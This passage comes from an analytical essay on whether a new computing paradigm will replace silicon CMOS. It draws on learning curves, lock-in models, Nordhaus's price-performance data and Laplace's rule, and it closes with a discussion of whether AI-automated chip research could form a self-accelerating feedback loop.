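| Method | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Minimum half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older light, through air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Same light, through water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Through water, pattern split in two | 193 nm | 1.35 | 18 nm |
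| Through water, pattern split in four | 193 nm | 1.35 | 9 nm |
| First EUV production machines | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

Putting water between the lens and the wafer allowed the older technology, deep-ultraviolet lithography, to print finer lines. Splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones then allowed it to print lines about as fine as those EUV printed in one exposure. This added many manufacturing steps for each layer of the chip.

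Much of the technology EUV depended on was also not ready. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask must be a nearly perfect mirror. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma. Around 2011 such sources delivered roughly 10 watts, while economical production needed about 250. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, delivered its first development models in 2006, but TSMC did not sell chips made with EUV in volume until 2019.

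A graph of EUV's resolution alone would not have predicted this delay, because resolution was never the main problem. All these changes took place within silicon manufacturing, and a new kind of switch would need more new complements than a new way of printing existing switches.

### Returns to effort instead of time

The best defence of Foster is that most of these tests put the wrong quantity on the horizontal axis. According to Gans and colleagues, he plotted performance against research effort. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show such a graph for the artificial heart, one of his examples, with survival time in weeks against cumulative laboratory-years of work.

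The choice of axis matters because

improvement per year = improvement per unit of effort × effort per year

A flat stretch in a technology's performance over time can mean that research has stopped improving it, or that few people are doing any. Gas-discharge lamps may have stagnated because engineers were working on something else. The lighting data cannot rule this out, and Sood and colleagues list the lack of data on research spending among their study's limitations.

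Chips show the reverse problem, because a test based on time would have missed their diminishing returns. Transistor counts doubled steadily between 1971 and 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold. If effort grew by a constant percentage each year, the second half of those doublings took about four times as much research as the first. Plotted against effort, progress was flattening throughout, as Foster would expect of a maturing technology.

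Even so, this curve need not have a ceiling. If each doubling takes 1.14 times as much research as the last, every tenfold increase in cumulative research eventually yields about 17 more doublings. Diminishing returns can make progress unaffordable even without a physical limit.

Without measurements of effort, however, this defence lets a believer in S-curves attribute any unexpected stall to a lack of research and any recovery to more of it. Such measurements are rare, and it is often unclear what to include in them, such as whether to count the wartime radar work that made tubes usable in computers.

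Gans and colleagues add that the curve depends on what researchers choose to do. Their main example is two companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries for electric cars. Better Place settled early on existing batteries and worked with established carmakers on cars whose batteries drivers could swap at its stations. Customers bought fewer than 1,500 of the cars, and the company closed in 2013. Tesla spent longer improving the batteries and eventually reached a mass market. A company that stops exploring early may therefore reach a plateau well below what the technology allows. But exploring longer is not always better. Genentech beat its rivals to synthetic human insulin by taking the less ambitious scientific route.

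Progress on Josephson junctions depended on the choice of material. The Japanese project's niobium junctions were better than IBM's lead ones, so IBM's results did not show the limits of the technology.

### A successor to CMOS

Foster's theory is useful as a warning against dismissing a challenger because it is currently worse than silicon. MOS transistors were much slower than bipolar ones for decades before they replaced them. The slowdown in silicon also makes the task easier. Suppose a challenger is a tenth as dense as CMOS and improves by 25 per cent a year. If CMOS density grows by only 6 per cent a year, as TSMC's plans imply, the challenger catches up in 14 years. It would never have caught up with an incumbent improving by 35 per cent. (Density is only one of the things buyers pay for, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

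The slowdown does not prove that CMOS is near its limit. SRAM density had almost stopped growing before chipmakers adopted nanosheet transistors, and TSMC expects density to grow faster again by 2028. That recovery may be short or long, and fitting an S-curve to the data cannot show which.

According to Adner and Kapoor, a new technology replaces an old one most slowly when it lacks complementary technologies it needs and the old one can still improve. Both conditions held for IBM's Josephson computer, which lacked fast memory while silicon kept improving. Today, photonic processors still need efficient converters, reversible chips need a proven resonator, and chipmakers can still extend CMOS with backside power and stacked transistors. On this account, most of today's challengers belong in the slowest group, however well their switches perform.

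None of these studies can be used to estimate how likely a successor is to appear at all. Sood and colleagues included only technologies that had reached the market, which would have excluded IBM's Josephson computer.

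## Why silicon CMOS is hard to displace

A challenger can have a better switch and still lose, because factories, software and engineers' skills are all suited to silicon. Economists call this lock-in. In the case of CMOS, lock-in has mostly delayed challengers whose merits researchers can measure in a laboratory. It could also hide a paradigm whose merits would appear only after years of heavy investment.

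### Manufacturing experience

A new chip is expensive largely because most copies don't work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90 per cent of early output can be faulty, and that experience can bring the faulty share below 10 per cent. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, a fall from 90 to 10 per cent cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth.

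The learning curve is the fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found an average fall of 20 per cent. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate about 22 per cent for foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the curve to deliberate work on yields, so part of the fall comes from research effort rather than volume alone.

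Suppose a CMOS manufacturer has made a million chips, which now cost $100 each, and a challenger has made a thousand. The CMOS manufacturer is ahead by about ten doublings of cumulative output. If each doubling cuts the cost per chip by 20 per cent, experience alone has reduced the CMOS chip's cost to about a ninth of what it was at a thousand chips. A challenger whose chip would cost a third as much with equal experience therefore starts at about $310 per chip. If the CMOS chip stays at $100, the challenger needs five more doublings, to about 34,000 chips, to match it. Selling at $100 until then would lose the challenger about $1.2 million.

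The size of the underlying advantage matters enormously:

| Challenger's cost advantage with equal experience | Output needed to match CMOS's cost, as a share of CMOS's cumulative output |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 57% |
| 2 times | 12% |
| 3 times | 3% |
| 10 times | 0.08% |

The size of CMOS's lead also depends on whether its cumulative output counts one generation of chips or all sixty years of them. Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one generation to the next, with marginally significant effects in only two of seven generations. If so, silicon manufacturers lose much of their lead each time they change products. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive carry-over in another kind of memory chip, and Goldberg and colleagues found that a foundry's experience with one process lowers its costs in others. All three studies compare silicon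 products with each other, so they can't show how much silicon experience would help a factory make superconducting circuits.

### Factories, software and complete systems

A factory costs roughly the same to build no matter how many of its chips sell. Goldberg and colleagues put the cost at about $2 billion, which looks far too low for the newest processes, since TSMC alone budgeted at least $60 billion for factories and equipment in 2026. Even at $2 billion, a company has to recover $2,000 per chip if it sells a million chips, but only $20 if it sells 100 million. According to Etiemble, only TSMC and Samsung could produce the most advanced chips by 2021, so this cost is also too high for most silicon manufacturers.

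Software gives silicon CMOS a different advantage, which grows with the number of users rather than the number of chips made. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, compares this to a railway gauge, which is worth more to each railway when more of its neighbours use it. Programmers write for the computers that most people own, and chip designers depend on expensive design software. A new kind of chip may need new versions of both the programs and the design software.

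Switching costs protect CMOS best where many customers each run many different programs. If rewriting a program costs $3 million and its owner spends $1 million a year running it, a new technology that halves the computing bill takes six years to save enough to cover the rewriting, and one that cuts it by 90% takes just over three. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running the same program, halving the bill covers the rewriting in about two days.

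Customers buy complete computers, and a better processor speeds up only part of one. If the processor accounts for 70 per cent of a program's running time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole program only 2.7 times. A challenger to silicon CMOS also has to supply suitable memory and connections, which IBM never managed to do in its Josephson project.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur showed how advantages that grow with use can decide which technology wins. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever technology pays better at that moment. Half of them initially prefer A, and their payoffs are

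payoff from A = a + r × (number of earlier buyers of A)

payoff from B = b + r × (number of earlier buyers of B)

where a is greater than b. These buyers switch to B once its lead exceeds (a − b)/r. If a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1, the switch comes when B is more than 20 buyers ahead. The other half initially prefer B and switch to A in the same way.

While neither technology leads by more than 20 buyers, each new buyer moves the lead up or down by one at random. The lead eventually passes 20, on average after about 440 buyers. From then on everybody buys the leading technology, even if it has less potential. A small subsidy for the other technology can't reverse this, because the difference in payoffs keeps growing. If each technology became less attractive as more people bought it, buyers would switch to the one that was behind, and the two would share the market. They can also share it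 if the gains from further use run out.

Silicon had technical advantages over gallium arsenide, so CMOS did not win by luck. Arthur mentions the two materials as competing technologies, but gallium arsenide's poor oxide and slow holes would have been handicaps however many people had adopted it. CMOS better fits another case he describes, in which users adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, their other equipment depends on it.

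In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that Arthur leaves out foresight and ownership. In one of his examples, the first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once more than 30 people have adopted it. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that a company that owned B and knew its potential could sell it cheaply to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. If the market settles on A because nobody knows that B is better, they do not consider the outcome inefficient. They count it as an avoidable mistake only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that B was better and still failed to profit from it.

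They also dispute the historical evidence. Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977, largely because its tapes recorded for longer. The economic historian Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in, replied that nobody should take it on faith that competition corrects such mistakes. Organizations and Markets' *Paul David on Path Dependence* (2007), a blog post that quotes him, finds the reply surprisingly weak.

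For computer hardware, Liebowitz and Margolis are at least partly right. Patents let a company own a new switch, and investors sometimes fund years of losses. In the example above, $1.2 million would have been a small price for a chip that eventually costs a third as much. But investors would have to believe the cost would fall before anyone had shown that it could, and a new factory would cost far more than the early losses.

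### The moving target

CMOS also improves while a challenger is in development. If a challenger's design is L times better than CMOS today and takes T years to reach the market, and CMOS doubles its performance every D years, then

lead at launch = L / 2^(T/D)

A tenfold lead with eight years of development gives these results:

| CMOS doubles every | Improvement of CMOS in eight years | Challenger's lead at launch | Lead needed today to be ten times better at launch |
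|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 40 times | 0.25 | 400 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 0.6 | 160 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | 2.5 | 40 times |
| 12 years | 1.6 times | 6.3 | 16 times |

If CMOS doubles every two years, the challenger is worse than CMOS by the time it arrives. *Computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf and Leland, 2015) gives harsher figures for the past, with CMOS doubling about every 18 months and a new device taking about ten years to reach mainstream use. At that pace, a challenger needed a hundredfold lead just to match CMOS at launch. The last row is close to the pace of density growth that TSMC's plans imply.

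The calculation assumes that the challenger's design does not improve for eight years. If the design improves as fast as CMOS, it keeps its whole lead, so developers who can revise a design cheaply are in a much better position.

However, most challengers start behind silicon. Etiemble compares carbon nanotube processors with silicon ones. A Stanford group built a computer with 178 nanotube transistors in 2013 and a processor with 14,000 in 2019, so the count doubled about once a year. The largest commercial silicon processor in 2019 had 39.5 billion transistors, which is 21 more doublings. If nanotube counts kept doubling every year, they would take about 40 years to catch up if silicon doubled every two years, and about 27 if it doubled every four. Two chips from one group are weak evidence for a trend, so these estimates are rough.

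### Etiemble's tenfold criterion

Etiemble concludes from the history of electronics that a new technology should be at least ten times better than the one it replaces. The earlier cases support this only in part:

| Change | Challenger's position when it entered or neared the market | Ten times better? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to tubes | About 1,000 times as fast | Yes | Replaced relays |
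| Tubes to transistors | A tenth of the power, but expensive | Just, on power | Replaced tubes |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Far fewer joints, but slow and much more expensive | Not on speed or price | Replaced separate transistors |
| Bipolar to MOS circuits | Denser and cheaper, but much slower | Not on speed | Replaced bipolar circuits |
| Silicon to Josephson junctions | About three times as fast (forecast) | No | Failed |
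| Silicon to gallium arsenide | Twice the clock speed, but no higher peak | No | Failed |

The criterion correctly rules out the two failures, but it would also have ruled out two of the four successes. Etiemble recognises the change to MOS as an exception and accepts that a technology without a huge lead can win on cost, size, power or scalability. This makes the criterion hard to refute, since almost any winner will have one of these advantages.

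Integrated circuits and MOS transistors both sold first to buyers who cared more about weight, density or cost than about speed, so neither had to beat the incumbent in its main market from the start. The criterion makes more sense for a challenger without such buyers. A challenger with a twofold advantage would need cumulative output equal to 12 per cent of CMOS's, while one with a tenfold advantage would need less than 0.1 per cent.

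### Slower silicon, AI spending and easier ways in

Shalf and Leland argue that rapid doubling and enormous scale made CMOS unbeatable outside narrow niches, and that the end of scaling changes this. The moving-target table supports them on density. But customers buy processors, which still improve faster than their transistors. If graphics processors keep doubling their energy efficiency every 2.7 years, a tenfold lead over them shrinks to 1.3-fold in eight years.

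Spending on AI makes software less of an obstacle for challengers, because a few companies run similar calculations on a huge scale and can afford to rewrite their programs for new hardware. But most of the money buys silicon chips, which adds to silicon's manufacturing experience and pays for its next factories. TSMC's budget for 2026 is more than 500 times the $110 million that the photonics company Neurophos raised that January. AI has probably made challengers easier to finance, but it has not clearly narrowed the gap between them and silicon.

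Manufacturers of a new technology can gain experience in a niche where they don't compete directly with CMOS, but this helps most when the niche's customers want the same improvements as the main market. Calculator makers wanted dense, low-cost MOS chips, and the same qualities later made MOS processors successful. Gallium arsenide has been used in radio equipment for decades but still hasn't displaced silicon in processors. Radio amplifiers contain few transistors, so making them gives manufacturers little reason to solve the problems of building dense logic.

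A challenger can also use silicon's own factories. Goldberg and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of semiconductor firms own no factory. These firms order from foundries, which spread their fixed costs over many customers' orders. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, attributes progress in microprocessors to the repeated adoption of better equipment from specialist suppliers. A challenger that uses a foundry benefits from that equipment too. Lightmatter and Lightelligence had foundries make their photonic processors.

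Integration with silicon works only for devices that silicon factories can handle, and it usually leaves CMOS in the product, as it does in photonic processors. Shalf and Leland expect one or more new technologies to reach mainstream use this way. It may be the most realistic route, but a technology that takes it starts as an addition to CMOS and may never replace it.

### Whether lock-in can hide a better paradigm

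Researchers can measure the speed and energy use of a single switch without building an industry. If the switch is much better, its developers can show investors the results, and companies have paid for such research even while silicon was thriving. Lock-in can still delay adoption for a long time. The MOS transistor was over thirty years old when it displaced bipolar circuits in mainframes, though its low speed also contributed to the delay.

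Other merits become visible only after many people have worked on a technology. Arthur's example is the steam car. Petrol cars took the lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam engine could be made about as light as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. That was only a calculation, and testing it properly would have required decades of development like those petrol engines had received.

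Liebowitz and Margolis would not call this a market failure if nobody could have known that steam was better. That is a reasonable judgement of the buyers, but a better technology could still have gone undeveloped. We cannot tell from the history of computing how often this has happened, because a paradigm that nobody developed leaves no performance data.

A paradigm that could reset diminishing returns would be especially easy to miss. It might start far behind CMOS, and its main advantage, faster improvement for the same research effort, would not show in its first devices. Anyone who required those devices to be ten times better than CMOS would reject it.

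## Whether successors arrived in time and whether returns rose

Since 1940 computer builders have moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to integrated circuits, and from bipolar to MOS circuits. The first three successors arrived before the old technology had clearly stalled, but CMOS may have come late. The move to tubes was the only one immediately followed by much faster growth in price-performance. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the smoothness of the overall price-performance curve depends partly on which machines and measures one chooses.

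### Nordhaus's price-performance series

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices with a clerk working by hand. Its unit of computing power is the speed of someone who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He rated early calculators by the time an addition takes. For computers up to about 1975, he relied mainly on a formula that combines word length, memory, and the time for calculation, input and output. He rated later machines with benchmarks that time real programs, such as chess or file compression.

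The cost of each machine includes 10 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation a year, spread over 2,000 hours of use, plus an estimate of operating costs. Nordhaus adjusted these costs for inflation.

Errors could build up when so many tests are linked. As a check, a colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On this arithmetic alone, it was 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk, compared with 410 billion in the linked series. The two figures agree well on the total improvement, but they do not check the growth in any particular decade.

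The cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when it was done by hand, and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. The most likely date for the break in the trend is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly growth rates.

| Period | Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
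|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Only two changes between consecutive rows are statistically clear, the accelerations after 1945 and after 1985. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline. Tubes and stored programs explain the first acceleration, but no new kind of switch appeared around 1985. MOS microprocessors, on sale since 1971, were spreading through personal computers at the time. Nordhaus attributes the huge gains of the last three decades in his data to improvements in one technology, the line of microprocessors that began with Intel's 4004.

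The burst of growth in price-performance after 1985 raised research productivity, but the gain did not last long enough to count as a reset. If the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues found was steady, effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and roughly doubled each decade. The logarithmic growth rate of price-performance more than tripled between 1975–85 and 1985–95, so research productivity by this measure rose by about three-quarters. By 1995–2006 growth had slowed and effort had doubled again, which left research productivity about 30 per cent below its 1975–85 level. The calculation is rough because it leaves out research on computer design and depends on how slow growth really was in 1975–85.

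### Earlier drafts, known faults and later data

The period of slow growth differs between versions of Nordhaus's series. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), growth in his 2001 draft was below 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 per cent from 1980. The final paper has a similar rate after 1980, about 90 per cent a year, but the 1960s no longer look slow, and the weak decade runs from 1975 to 1985. The sample also grew, from 187 devices in Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002) to 253 in the final paper.

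Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. AI Impacts notes that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, using prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum. Their finding is not fully independent confirmation, because Nordhaus's final paper also draws on McCallum's data. The mix of machines may also distort the trend. The median device in Nordhaus's sample was only twice as powerful in the 1980s as in the 1970s and had half as much memory, presumably because the sample now included small personal computers as well as large machines.

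The published figures contain some errors. A table in the 2007 paper gives the typical cost of a million units of computing power as $26 in the 1940s and $76 in the 1950s. The paper's own growth rates imply about 76 cents for the 1950s, so the exponent is probably wrong. AI Impacts found that the vertical axis of the cost chart in the 2001 draft was off by about seven orders of magnitude. In its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, AI Impacts also warns that the figures in a draft's appendix differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, which it had not had time to investigate. An error that changes every value by the same factor would not affect the growth rates.

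The early data are a bigger problem, because Nordhaus considered them reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. The flat line before 1945 could be missing some real progress, though hardly enough to remove the break.

For more recent years, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched benchmark scores to the prices of processor chips rather than whole computers, so their rates are not an exact continuation of Nordhaus's.

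| Period | Conventional processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 57% a year | |
| 2005–15 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 21% |

The 3 per cent figure averages four benchmarks, and on one of them computing became more expensive. Without that benchmark, growth after 2015 was about 9 per cent a year. Either way, improvement in conventional processors slowed sharply after Dennard scaling ended. Improvement in graphics processors slowed less, but they use the same CMOS transistors in a different design, so they do not count as a successor.

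### The four changes compared

The growth figures in this table come from Nordhaus's series and describe whole computers, while the column before it describes the switches or circuits.

| Change | State of the predecessor | Overlap | First gain | Yearly growth before and after | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to tubes | Relay computers only a few years old | About 2 years | Switching 1,000 times faster | 0.6%, then 57% | Rose steeply, but much of the work was for radar and telephones |
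| Tubes to transistors | Still shrinking, weak signs of a stall | About 5 years | Energy efficiency 6 to 10 times better | 57%, then 53% | Not counted, almost certainly rose |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Transistors improving, hand wiring near its limit | About 5 years | Fewer joints, but higher prices | 53%, then 44% | Semiconductor sales rose 2.5-fold in the 1960s |
| Bipolar to MOS circuits | Too hot to pack more densely, but still fastest | Over 20 years | Denser and cheaper, but slower | 24%, then 110%, then 84% | Rose about 7% a year |

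The first two overlaps are between machines in Nordhaus's sample. The last relay computer in his sample dates from 1944, but engineers completed a few more after it, so the overlap with relay computers was longer in practice. The final overlap runs from the first microprocessor to the mid-1990s, when CMOS mainframes displaced bipolar ones.

The first three changes are weak tests of whether a successor arrives when it is needed, because the old switch could still have improved when the new one took over. Bipolar circuits had a more serious problem with heat. If that caused the slow decade after 1975, CMOS arrived about ten years late. But transistor counts kept doubling throughout that decade, and the series by Koomey and colleagues shows no obvious gap in the energy efficiency of computers up to 1981. The slowdown may therefore have had more to do with prices or the choice of machines than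 with bipolar transistors.

The case for a reset is strongest for vacuum tubes. The logarithmic growth rate of price-performance rose about 75-fold after 1945, so research effort would have had to rise as much for research productivity to stay the same. That is possible, since very few people had worked on automatic computers before the war.

Growth was slightly lower after the changes to transistors and integrated circuits than before them, while research effort was almost certainly rising, so by this measure research productivity fell both times. The result for integrated circuits is surprising, because the cost of each component on a chip dropped so quickly in the 1960s. One reason may be that chips took years to reach most computers. Even computers that used them also needed memory, printers and a power supply, so a reset in one component can be hard to detect in the price of the whole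 machine.

### The overfitting charge

A curve overfits when the person drawing it has so many choices that it would match the past even if there were no rule behind it. Kurzweil's curve may overfit, because he had several choices in explaining only about four transitions between hardware paradigms.

He could choose what counts as a paradigm, and has counted both five and four. Nordhaus divides the same history into seven stages, beginning with manual arithmetic and mechanical calculators. He gives integrated circuits no separate stage and groups them with transistors until the microprocessor arrives. The early transitions on his list brought little progress. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

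The choice of which machines and costs to count matters even more. Kurzweil's chart shows computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, a gain of about 10,000-fold. Nordhaus's trend shows a gain of about 12-fold over the same years, nearly all of it after 1945. The estimates may differ partly because Nordhaus includes operating costs, whereas Kurzweil divides speed by the price of the machine. The two series are much closer from 1950 on. The claim that growth was steady through the earliest paradigms therefore depends on the years with the worst data and the largest disagreement between the two series.

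Logarithmic scales make slowdowns look small. If growth from 1975 to 1985 had matched the decade before, a dollar in 1985 would have bought over four times as much computation as it did. Nordhaus's chart of costs spans 15 powers of ten, so on a copy 15 centimetres high, that shortfall is only about 6 millimetres. A logarithmic scale is still the right one for exponential growth, but it helps to check the slope in each decade as well as the overall line.

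Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, makes a similar charge against the best-known trend in computing. He argues that Moore's law "never was valid" and seemed to hold because its users kept changing what it meant:

- In 1965 Moore described a yearly doubling of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component.
- In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and forecast a doubling every two years.
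- In the 1980s people began to speak of transistor counts doubling every 18 months.
- In the 1990s they applied the same 18 months to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

Tuomi also objects to the data. Moore's 1975 calculation treated a memory chip with 16,384 bits as if it had 64,000 components, although his own chart put it near 32,000. In a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips fell below the trend line for component counts by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The line fitted only the most complex chips anyone could make. Mollick (2006) likewise finds the praise for Moore's law inconsistent with its actual performance.

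Tuomi cites estimates that quality-adjusted prices for desktop computers halved every 50 months between 1976 and 1989 and every 24 months in the late 1990s. These rates are far slower than Nordhaus's. He counts only computing power, which makes progress look faster, while standard price indexes cover the whole computer. A buyer in late 2005 paid $809 for a Dell whose processor cost $218, and the rest of the price went on parts such as disks and the case, which were probably not getting cheaper as fast.

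Kurzweil can answer much of this. He treats Moore's law as the curve of a single paradigm, so errors in the law need not affect the longer trend in computation per dollar. He also doesn't need a fixed doubling time, since growth speeds up in his model. Nordhaus's data support him on the size of the change. Even in the slowest decade after 1945, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew to about nine times what it had been. Tuomi's claim that Moore's law was never valid is true of an exact 18-month doubling, but it poorly describes an industry that improved this fast.

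However, the answer makes the theory somewhat less regular and therefore less useful for forecasting. Growth in Nordhaus's series slowed for three decades in a row and then sped up abruptly, and Kurzweil's model predicts neither the slowdown nor the abrupt acceleration.

Tuomi's account of what kept the chip industry going is more damaging to Kurzweil's argument. He says the industry ran into trouble several times and was rescued by new customers: first makers of digital clocks and calculators, then makers of minicomputers and mainframes, then buyers of the IBM PC in the mid-1980s, and finally users of the web. The third rescue came just as growth in Nordhaus's series sped up. If Tuomi is right, money from new markets drove much of the progress that Kurzweil credits to new paradigms.

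Choosing computing as the example is also a form of selection. Nordhaus considers its productivity gains far larger than those of any other good or service on record. Relative to wages, electricity became 6 per cent cheaper a year in the half-century after its introduction, while computing became 47 per cent cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War. If each successor in every field had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, one field in 16 would have four timely successions in a row by luck, and anyone looking for a striking case of continuous progress would pick such a field.

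### What four successes are worth

Even without any selection, four successes are weak evidence of the underlying rate. If each successor had a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time, there would be about a one in four chance that all four did. With a 50 per cent chance each, it would still be one in 16.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record into a forecast. It assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After s successes in n cases,

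chance that the next case succeeds = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Four timely successors in four cases give 5/6. The answer changes with the way one counts:

| Record | Timely | Not timely | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's four handovers | 4 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| The same, with the years since Dennard scaling ended as a failure | 4 | 1 | 5/7, or 71% |
| Only the three handovers after relays, with that failure | 3 | 1 | 4/6, or 67% |
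| The four changes compared above, with CMOS late and that failure | 3 | 2 | 4/7, or 57% |

It seems fair to count the years since Dennard scaling ended as a case where no successor arrived in time. Conventional processors began to improve much more slowly after 2005, and no new kind of switch has replaced CMOS in the two decades since. The best argument against this view is that CMOS stalled only by some measures. Transistor counts kept rising, and graphics processors still improved by about a fifth each year after 2015. Judged only by those measures, CMOS has not yet stalled, so it is too early to say whether a successor will arrive in time.

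Each figure is very uncertain. With four successes and one failure, Laplace's assumptions leave a 5 per cent chance that the true success rate is below 42 per cent. A high chance that one successor will arrive in time also does not support Kurzweil's "invariably". After four successes in four, Laplace's rule gives only a one-in-three chance that the next ten successors would all arrive in time.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the next handover will be like the earlier ones. But a successor to CMOS has to displace an industry with decades of manufacturing experience and hundreds of billions of dollars in factories, whereas tubes had to displace only a handful of relay computers. Even a 5/7 chance of complete replacement therefore looks optimistic.

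These figures don't measure a particular challenger's chance of winning. Besides the four winners, engineers tried Tinkertoy modules, micromodules, thin-film circuits, molecular electronics, cryotrons, Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and optical logic, none of which became the standard way to build computers. Four of these twelve challengers won, and the true share is probably lower because small failed projects leave few records.

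Succession can be likely even if most challengers fail, because only one has to succeed. If each of the twenty candidates that Kurzweil counted in 2000 had an independent chance of about 9 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 5/6. The failure of IBM's Josephson project was therefore only slight evidence against succession in general, and past successions are no reason to expect much from photonic or reversible chips in particular. But the chances are not independent, because all the challengers face the same improving incumbent and many lack suitable memory or software. They are therefore likely to fail together, which makes the chance of at least one success much lower than 5/6.

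## Whether automated research could find a high-return paradigm

People have done nearly all the research on every hardware paradigm so far. AI systems could add far more research effort, and better chips would let more of them run. Some researchers expect this feedback loop to speed up hardware progress even though each improvement is harder than the last. But a new paradigm also needs test wafers, pilot lines and factories, and faster thinking would shorten only part of that work.

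### The chip-technology loop

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a loop in which AI takes over all the intellectual work of researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, the chips run more AI, and the AI does more chip research. Building more factories is part of a separate loop, which they expect AI and robots to automate later.

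They think it about 65 per cent likely that the chip-technology loop would keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Their main evidence is that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) takes the same figure from Bloom and colleagues' work on Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about every 10.3 years and transistor counts doubled every two, which gives about 5.2 doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of research effort.

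This is compatible with falling research productivity. Each doubling of transistor counts took 1.14 times as much research as the one before. Suppose AI did all of that research, and chips that were twice as good ran twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling would then take 0.57 times as long as the one before (1.14/2). Progress would speed up as long as the research needed per doubling less than doubled each time, and slow down if it more than doubled.

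The answer therefore depends on the measure of progress used. The table assumes that research effort still doubles every 10.3 years, although Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014.

| Measure of progress | Doubling time | Doublings per doubling of research | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling in the loop, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 5.2 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
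| Price-performance of graphics processors, 2015–22 | 3.6 years | 2.8 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Density in TSMC's plans | 12 years | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The loop speeds up by the first two measures and slowly fades by the third. Density is a pessimistic measure because chips can improve in other ways. But the figure of five is too optimistic for AI because it includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure for thinking alone, and they expect it to fall further as chips approach physical limits, though probably not below one.

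In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth runs away once the automated share of hardware research, multiplied by the number of doublings, exceeds one. On the optimistic figure of five doublings, AI would need to automate just over 20 per cent of the research. At 2.8 doublings the share rises to about 35 per cent, and at 0.9 even full automation of hardware research would not be enough by itself. The model assumes that ever more AI labour can make up for slow progress on the tasks left to people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a later version, finds that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. That condition is hard to meet for chips, where some of the bottlenecks are physical, such as furnaces and wafers.

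A weak form of the loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that better chips power better chip design tools. Research productivity fell anyway, although people were still doing most of the research.

### Why the loop would need a reset

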